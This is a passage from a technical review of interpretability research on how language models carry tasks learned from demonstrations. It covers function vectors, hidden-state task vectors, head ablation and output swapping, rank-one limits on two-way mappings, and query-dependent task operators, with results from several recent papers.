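### When damage, readability and repair are not enough

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much one can infer from removing heads and swapping their outputs. The study covered three instruction-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters and five kinds of short problem, such as arithmetic and comparing numbers. It applied four tests to selected heads:

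1. Necessity: setting the heads' outputs to zero harms one kind of problem more than the others.
2. Decodability: a linear readout can identify the problem from the heads' outputs.
3. Reversal: after removal, restoring the original outputs in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Transfer: moving the outputs into a different prompt makes the model perform the source prompt's computation.

In Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on problems about adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's outputs over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 with a control source that did not change the requested computation, so the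 swap had moved something broader than the operation.

That head is in the model's first layer, so it reads the tokens before any other layer has processed them. It seems more likely to pass on the wording of the prompt than an already computed representation of the operation. Removing the wording would make the answer worse and restoring it would make the answer better, so the head could pass the first three tests without representing an operation.

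Eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests in Quirke's main comparison, and all eight failed the fourth. The full transfer test covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem. Quirke selected the heads by how much damage removing them caused, and used direct questions instead of demonstrations, so they are not function-vector heads. The study therefore gives reason to be cautious about the inference, but it doesn't show that function-vector heads would fail.

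A failed transfer does not prove that the information is absent either. As a check on the method, Quirke inserted a known function vector into prompts that left the task open, and success on a comparison task rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero. A vector can therefore be sufficient to induce a task when the prompt leaves it open, but still fail to override an instruction.

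### Removing concept heads and function-vector heads

Concept vectors had little effect when inserted into zero-shot prompts, but the model might still rely on the attention heads that write them. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. After three demonstrations, each model chose one of four options to complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, with words in place of the letters.

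They ranked all heads twice, by estimated average indirect effect (function-vector heads) and by how consistently each head represented the pattern across alphabets and formats (concept heads). They then set increasing numbers of heads to zero from the top of each ranking and compared the accuracy with that after removing the same number of random heads. Averaged over models, the extra loss of accuracy peaked at 42.6 percentage points for function-vector heads, with 12.5% of all heads removed, and at 20.7 points for concept heads, with 19.5% removed. In all 17 models, removing heads by either ranking reduced accuracy more than random removal did over the first 30% of heads.

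So models seem to need the concept heads, although less than the function-vector heads. But a head can rank high on both lists. Yin and Steinhardt had kept the top heads of one list while removing those of the other, but Pinier and colleagues did not. Some of the loss from removing concept heads may therefore come from heads that are also function-vector heads. The random heads also did not come from the same layers as the heads they were compared with.

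Removing the top 800 function-vector heads from Llama 3.1 70B, about 16% of its heads, reduced its accuracy to zero. If the model had lost only the pattern, it would still have chosen among the four options and been right about 25% of the time, so some of the damage was not specific to the task.

Removing so many heads at random is also not a neutral baseline. Pinier and colleagues identified heads that attend mainly to a symbol that occurs only once. Llama 3.1 70B still scored 63.5% with 800 of these heads removed, but its median score fell below 50% when 800 random heads were removed. The random sets evidently included heads that the model needs. Removing a chosen set of heads can therefore do no more harm than random removal and still cause a substantial loss, so such a result does not show that the chosen heads are unnecessary.

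### What each combination of results permits

Insertion, removal and swapping can each succeed or fail independently, so eight combinations are possible. In the table, "removal hurts" means that removal harms this task more than removing comparable heads does, and more than it harms other tasks. "Swap works" means that the swap makes the model perform the source prompt's task more than the control swaps do.

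| Insertion | Removal | Swap | What one can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Hurts | Works | The vector is sufficient, and the model relies on its heads, which carry task information |
| Works | Hurts | Fails | The vector is sufficient and the model needs its heads, perhaps for something other than the task |
| Works | No effect | Works | The model can use the information but also has another route |
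| Works | No effect | Fails | The vector can trigger the task, with no evidence that the model ordinarily uses it |
| Fails | Hurts | Works | The heads carry task information that takes effect only alongside the rest of the prompt |
| Fails | Hurts | Fails | The model needs the heads for an unknown reason |
| Fails | No effect | Works | The heads can redirect a run but are neither sufficient nor necessary |
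| Fails | No effect | Fails | No evidence of a role, provided that the tests can detect a known case |

Function-vector heads belong in one of the first two rows. Yin and Steinhardt removed these heads and also tested adding the sum of the heads' average outputs to prompts with shuffled answers, which restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in most models. But they did not swap the heads' outputs between tasks. Concept heads probably belong in the fifth or sixth row, although the evidence on insertion and removal comes from different tasks.

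Even the first row supports a claim about the heads rather than the averaged vector, because removing a head also removes what it writes about the particular query and demonstrations. To test the averaged vector, one could run ordinary prompts and replace each selected head's output with its average for the same task, then repeat with its average over all tasks. If accuracy holds up under the first replacement but not the second, the model needs only the task average from those heads. If accuracy falls sharply in both cases, the model also depends on what the heads write for the individual prompt.

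## Tasks that one fixed vector cannot carry

Hendel and colleagues' equation requires one small vector to summarise everything the later layers need from the demonstrations. For some tasks that models learn well from demonstrations, no such vector seems to exist, or at least the usual method seems to fail to extract one. These tasks include swapping the case of a letter, counting the colours in a short list and giving an answer in several parts.

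### A vector that acts like one demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the demonstrations in the prompt. The paper's 2026 version calls it a representative demonstration.

The idea comes from linear transformers, simplified models with attention layers but no perceptrons and no step that makes the attention weights sum to one. As in the small models of Yang, Lin and colleagues, the model must infer a linear function from pairs of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$. Here both are lists of numbers, and a hidden matrix relates them. A blank token between $x_i$ and $y_i$ stands in for the arrow.

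Dong and colleagues looked for settings of the model's parameters that training would leave unchanged. At the settings they found, the first layer joins each input to its output and adds a weighted sum of all the pairs to each arrow. If $X$ and $Y$ are matrices whose columns are the inputs and outputs, and $\beta$ contains the weights, the arrow holds a blended input $X\beta$ and a blended output $Y\beta$, apart from scaling.

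When an experimenter inserts this state into a zero-shot prompt, the model has only one pair to learn from. A one-layer linear transformer estimates the hidden matrix by multiplying outputs by inputs, so its estimate is

$$W = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

and its answer to a query $x$ is

$$Wx = Y\beta\,\big[(X\beta)\cdot x\big]$$

The bracket is a single number, so every answer is a multiple of $Y\beta$, which means the estimated matrix has rank one. With $n$ separate demonstrations, the estimate is a sum of $n$ rank-one matrices and can have rank up to $n$.

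In these linear models, the vectors at the arrows did not improve ordinary predictions. Dong and colleagues show that these vectors become useful if training randomly deletes tokens, because the vectors then act as backups for lost demonstrations. They suggest, but do not test, that other disturbances, such as normalisation, have the same effect in language models.

### Mappings that run in both directions

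A rank-one map cannot handle most tasks that run both ways, such as "a → A, B → b". The proof is short. Suppose that $W$ has rank one and that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, where neither $x$ nor $y$ is zero. Since all outputs of $W$ lie on one line, $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

$$x = Wy = W(cx) = c\,Wx = c\,y = c^2x$$

so $c^2 = 1$, and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. The map can copy a vector or reverse its sign, but it cannot swap two unrelated vectors.

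Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations per prompt. They combined eight ordinary tasks with their inverses, and the table gives accuracy for six of them.

| Two-way task | Vector, each direction alone | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
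| Singular and plural | 0.78, 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and Italian | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and French | 0.84, 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present and past tense | 0.91, 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The letter task is the clearest case. The model swaps case perfectly with demonstrations, but with the vector it tends to give the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. On three of the eight tasks, Llama-7B scored below 60% even with demonstrations, so those results are weaker evidence about the vector. The vector did well on copying (0.98) and antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with demonstrations). Dong and colleagues match these two exceptions to $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

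A simpler explanation is that each vector makes the model work in only one direction. The model would then have about half its accuracy on the one-way tasks, or 0.48 for letter case, 0.48 for "-ing" forms and 0.38 for Italian, which is not far from the measured 0.55, 0.41 and 0.47. The dummy query could cause this one-way behavior. After "d →", the state at the arrow may already encode "answer in uppercase", which suits a real query only if it is also in lowercase. Sorting the errors by whether the dummy and real queries were of the same kind would test this.

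### From linear models to language models

To connect the theory with language models, Dong and colleagues measured how much each attention weight affected the prediction. Around layer 10, each demonstration's output drew mainly on its own pair. In layer 12, just before the layer where insertion worked best, the last arrow drew on all the outputs. The steps in the linear model follow the same order, but these measurements show only where information flows, not whether the later layers apply a rank-one map.

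That further step assumes that the later layers work out the task from scratch, treating the inserted state as an example to fit. But a language model's weights already encode a good deal of French, so the vector may only have to select an existing ability. The step also assumes that perceptrons and other nonlinear parts do not remove the limit.

The rank-one limit rules out tasks that the task vector can do. A rank-one map can produce only multiples of one vector, so it could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, yet the task vector does this with 91% accuracy. Even copying two unrelated letters requires rank two, but the proof considers only one pair at a time. The theory therefore does not explain why the vector succeeds in each direction separately but fails when the task combines them.

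Todd and colleagues proved that adding a fixed vector cannot directly turn each word of an antonym pair into the other. The rank-one argument allows the swap if the two words' vectors are exact opposites. Both arguments describe models without nonlinear steps after the insertion, and they reach different conclusions about a task that real models perform.

The comparison between the vector and a single demonstration is also imprecise. In Llama-13B, the vector averaged 72.3% accuracy in zero-shot prompts, about the same as two demonstrations (72.9%). On linguistic tasks it reached 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one demonstration. The vector blends ten examples, so it might be a better example than any one of them. If so, the claim that it "acts like one demonstration" predicts little about its accuracy.

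Several vectors might work better than one. Dong and colleagues inserted a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that already had four demonstrations. On two-way tasks, accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one at the last arrow, and 72.5% with one at each arrow. The extra vectors added only 2.1 points, which is a small gain given that results varied by about a point between trials.

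The Llama-7B results are good evidence that the usual extraction fails on two-way tasks. Some other single vector might still work, since trained task vectors can succeed where extracted ones fail.

### Separate vectors for the parts of an answer

Many everyday tasks also need more than one word of output. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built a dataset of 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. They used two large Qwen models to discard unsuitable instructions and write at least 30 examples for each of the rest. The tasks range from classification to rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole.

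They tested the hidden-state task vector in Llama-3-8B, extracting it from prompts with seven demonstrations. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for format and, separately, for correctness. Across 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, the vector worked best at the 15th of 32 layers, although the choice of layer mattered little for editing and describing. Even at the best layer, the average correctness score was below 3. Format scores were higher, which suggests that the vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not enough information to get it right.

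The vector worked for translating a sentence into French and for rewriting one in the imperative. When the task was to label each word with its part of speech, the model repeated the sentence when given the vector, but labelled every word when given demonstrations. The average score is a rough guide because some tasks in the dataset are vague or badly generated, and the scores depend on the judge.

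Tikhonov and colleagues used a task with three fixed parts to find out what was missing. The language model read a description of a car and had to write the car's colour, city and model in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, as in `"color":"red"`. At each token of the new answer, the researchers replaced the hidden state in layer 15 with the state from the matching token in the last demonstration. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

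| Next token | No insertion | Vector at the arrow | State from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The names are weak evidence of a subtask vector. Every demonstration contains the same names, so a state saved just before "color" may simply carry that word. The values are stronger evidence. If the demonstration described a green car and the new car is red, a state that carried the answer would produce "green". The model gave the right colour with an average probability of 0.61, so the inserted state must make it look for a colour in the new description.

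The comparison is uneven, though, because it inserts the vector at the arrow once but the matching states at every step. Inserting the arrow's vector again at the later tokens would show whether those tokens require different information or only a repeated insertion.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested task vectors on tasks that combined up to three operations, such as giving an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so that "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". A task vector from the colon before the answer supported only the first operation. When they inserted states at the commas inside the answer, states from the colon gave at most 0.4% accuracy on the next word, while states from the matching commas gave 30 to 46% in three Gemma 3 models and 20 to 29% in three Qwen3 models.

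The later tokens therefore need their own information. But the matching states did not help with words beyond the next one, and they recovered less than vectors for single tasks do. Li and colleagues think each later subtask depends on a combination of the states at the colon and the comma.

### Where a transferable vector appears

Li and colleagues also asked when the task vector forms. Their prompts repeat "Q:" and "A:", so every task has the same formatting tokens. They saved hidden states at the "Q", the colon after it, the line break, the "A" and the final colon, and inserted each at the matching token in a zero-shot prompt. For each token, they searched for the layer that worked best.

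Across 14 simple tasks, the state at the final colon usually restored the task, while the states at the other formatting tokens restored almost nothing. As Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations up to 32, the vector at the final colon improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Yet a simple linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens. It remained accurate on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, so it was not just detecting different words.

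Information about the task is thus present at most tokens, but the model seems to make it usable only just before it answers, which explains the phrase "just-in-time". Part of the contrast may still come from where the state is inserted. When Li and colleagues took a state from the colon after "Q" and inserted it at the final colon, it partly restored some tasks, so it must contain some usable information.

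Counting was an exception even at the final colon. All three Gemma 3 models learned to count the colours or fruits in a list of three words from 32 demonstrations, but the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. One explanation is that counting needs intermediate results, and replacing a hidden state erases any that the model has already stored there. This is less convincing for Qwen3, where vectors also failed on English-to-French translation and on picking the first of five words. Neither task obviously needs more intermediate results than the tasks on which vectors worked.

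Li and colleagues repeated the tests with head-sum function vectors, choosing the heads separately for each task. In Qwen3, these vectors also worked mainly at the final colon and covered only the first operation in mixed tasks. In Gemma 3, they failed to induce the tasks in zero-shot prompts. Hidden-state task vectors worked in the same Gemma models, so the failure does not mean those models lack task information. Li and colleagues suspect that the vectors were too weak, because Gemma 3's hidden states grow in later layers and its normalisation differs. Replacing the hidden state avoids this problem because the inserted state already has a normal length. They did not report testing stronger vectors, which would be the obvious next step.

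### Letting the vector depend on the query

Instead of inserting more fixed vectors, one can compute a different vector for each query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* starts from the aim that the model should give the same probabilities with the vector as with demonstrations. It measures the difference as

$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{demonstrations}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

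Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 with demonstrations, but 0.6 and 0.4 with the vector. The model chooses "positive" in both cases, so its accuracy is the same, but the divergence is about 0.23.

The measure requires only the model's own output with demonstrations, not correct answers. In tests of four extraction methods on two models, lower values usually went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6. However, the measure covers only the task's label words and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so a vector could get a perfect score even if it left the model almost certain to output something other than a label word.

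To reduce this difference, the paper fits a linear map. With $h_{\text{zs}}$ for the last token's zero-shot state in the final layer and $h_{\text{icl}}$ for its state with demonstrations, the vector for a query $x$ is

$$v(x) = W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$$

A regression on 256 unlabelled queries fits the matrix $W$ so that $Wh_{\text{zs}}$ is as close as possible to $h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{zs}}$, with a penalty for large entries in $W$.

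Suppose, for example, that one entry of the state is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and that demonstrations change these to +3 and −3. The changes are +2 and −2, which average to zero, so adding a mean-difference vector leaves the entry unchanged. Multiplying the entry by 3 gives the right value in both cases.

With Llama-3.1-8B on eight classification datasets, the linear map averaged 75.21% accuracy. A constant vector averaged 55.72%, which was worse than using no vector (63.48%). Replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised accuracy to 77.74%, and ordinary prompts with 30 demonstrations reached 82.66%.

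But the comparison puts the constant vector at a disadvantage, because all three corrections enter in the final layer, where a fixed vector can only shift each label's score by the same amount for every text. The hidden-state task vector, inserted in an earlier layer, reached 70.75% on the same datasets. The map's advantage over a well-placed fixed vector is therefore between four and five points rather than almost 20. The map is also much larger, with almost 17 million entries to the vector's 4,096.

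### Rescaling the output of every head

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from the attention heads instead. Write $u$ for a head's output at a query token, $v_i$ for the value vectors it reads and $\alpha_i$ for its attention weights. Let $C$ be the set of tokens in the demonstrations, and let $u'$ be what the head would write if it could not attend to them. Then

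$$u = w\,u' + b, \qquad w = \sum_{i \notin C}\alpha_i, \qquad b = \sum_{i \in C}\alpha_i v_i$$

If three-quarters of a head's attention is on the demonstrations, then $w = 0.25$. The demonstrations scale the output the head would have without them, $u'$, by $w$ and add their own contribution, $b$. For an entry where $u' = 8$ and $b = 3$, the output is $0.25 \times 8 + 3 = 5$.

The identity holds exactly for any set of tokens because it follows from the arithmetic of attention, so it is not evidence of how models learn tasks. Whether $w$ and $b$ can be the same for every query is an empirical question. Xiong and colleagues average them over 32 unlabelled prompts that share the same eight demonstrations. They compute a separate set of averages for each formatting token, one set for all the tokens of the query's content, and one for all generated tokens. In a zero-shot run, they replace every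 head's output $u'$ with $\bar w u' + \bar b$. The intervention depends on the query because $u'$ does.

They compared these task operators with earlier methods on four models and eight tasks. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B on five of them.

| Task | Zero-shot | Hidden-state task vector | Head-sum function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
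| Letters to uppercase | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse a list of letters | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Remove repeated letters | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| School arithmetic problems | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

The operators did better than the fixed vectors on all five tasks, most clearly on reversing a list. A function vector came fairly close to the operator on removing repeated letters in Qwen3-8B, but reached only 2.3% in both Llama models. Whether a fixed vector is enough evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

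The arithmetic results are harder to interpret because Xiong and colleagues read the model's answer from the words after "The answer is", a phrase that appears in the demonstrations. The operator may produce some of the improvement by conveying this phrase rather than a way of solving problems.

The operators also act at far more places than a vector does. When Xiong and colleagues restricted them to the formatting tokens in Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 39.1% to 7.8% on reversing lists and from 17.2% to 9.4% on removing repeats, where a function vector reached 16.4%. Accuracy on translation stayed at 67.2%. For the harder list tasks, much of the operators' advantage therefore comes from acting on the query's content and the generated tokens, as the experiments with commas and JSON suggest.

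Xiong and colleagues also removed one part of the formula at a time at the formatting tokens. Using only $w$ or only $b$, refitted in each case, gave 0% on all five word and letter tasks, so they conclude that both parts are necessary. But a fixed task vector in one layer gets 92.2% on uppercase letters in the same model, so fixed additions can work even though a fixed addition to every head failed. That failure may come from small errors that build up when every layer is changed.

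### The model's mechanism or a closer imitation

The linear map mainly imitates the result of the model's computation, since it is applied after the last layer and trained by regression to reproduce that result. In a transfer experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B classified sentences as subjective or objective with 90.2% accuracy when given a map from the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B, but with only 76.0% accuracy when given demonstrations. Because the map outperformed the smaller model's own in-context learning by 14 points, it cannot be a description of that learning.

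The case for task operators is stronger, because demonstrations can affect the query's tokens only through the attention heads. If every $w$ and $b$ were exact for the query, the zero-shot run would reproduce the full-prompt run, apart from small effects of token position. Using averages in a zero-shot run is therefore nearly the same as running the full prompt with the demonstrations' contribution made identical for every query. On translation in Qwen3-8B, this lowers the score by less than two points, so the model seems to need very little query-specific information from the demonstrations. The score drops by 11 points on removing repeated letters and by 12 on arithmetic problems.

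For translation, this supports Hendel and colleagues' idea that the model can use a summary of the demonstrations that does not depend on the query. It gives less support to the idea that the summary is small. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, each with one value for $w$ and 128 for $b$, so an operator contains about 132,000 numbers for each kind of token, 32 times as many as a hidden-state task vector. Many of these numbers may be unnecessary, since Xiong and colleagues found that a small share of the layers and tokens accounts for much of the effect.

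Xiong and colleagues also note that averaging over more prompts lowered the operator's accuracy at reversing lists in Llama-3.1-8B from 56.3% to 51.6%, closer to the 48.4% with demonstrations. They take this as a sign of faithfulness, but the change is six of the 128 test items. Comparing the probabilities over the whole vocabulary for each query would be a better test.

No one has reported how either method performs on two-way mappings. Xiong and colleagues took their word pairs from Dong and colleagues' data but used them in only one direction. If an operator averaged over both kinds of query could swap the case of letters, the demonstrations' contribution would not need to change with the query, and the failure in Llama-7B would come from compressing that contribution into one state at one token. If the operator failed too, as the single vector does, the model would probably be using the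 demonstrations differently for each kind of query.
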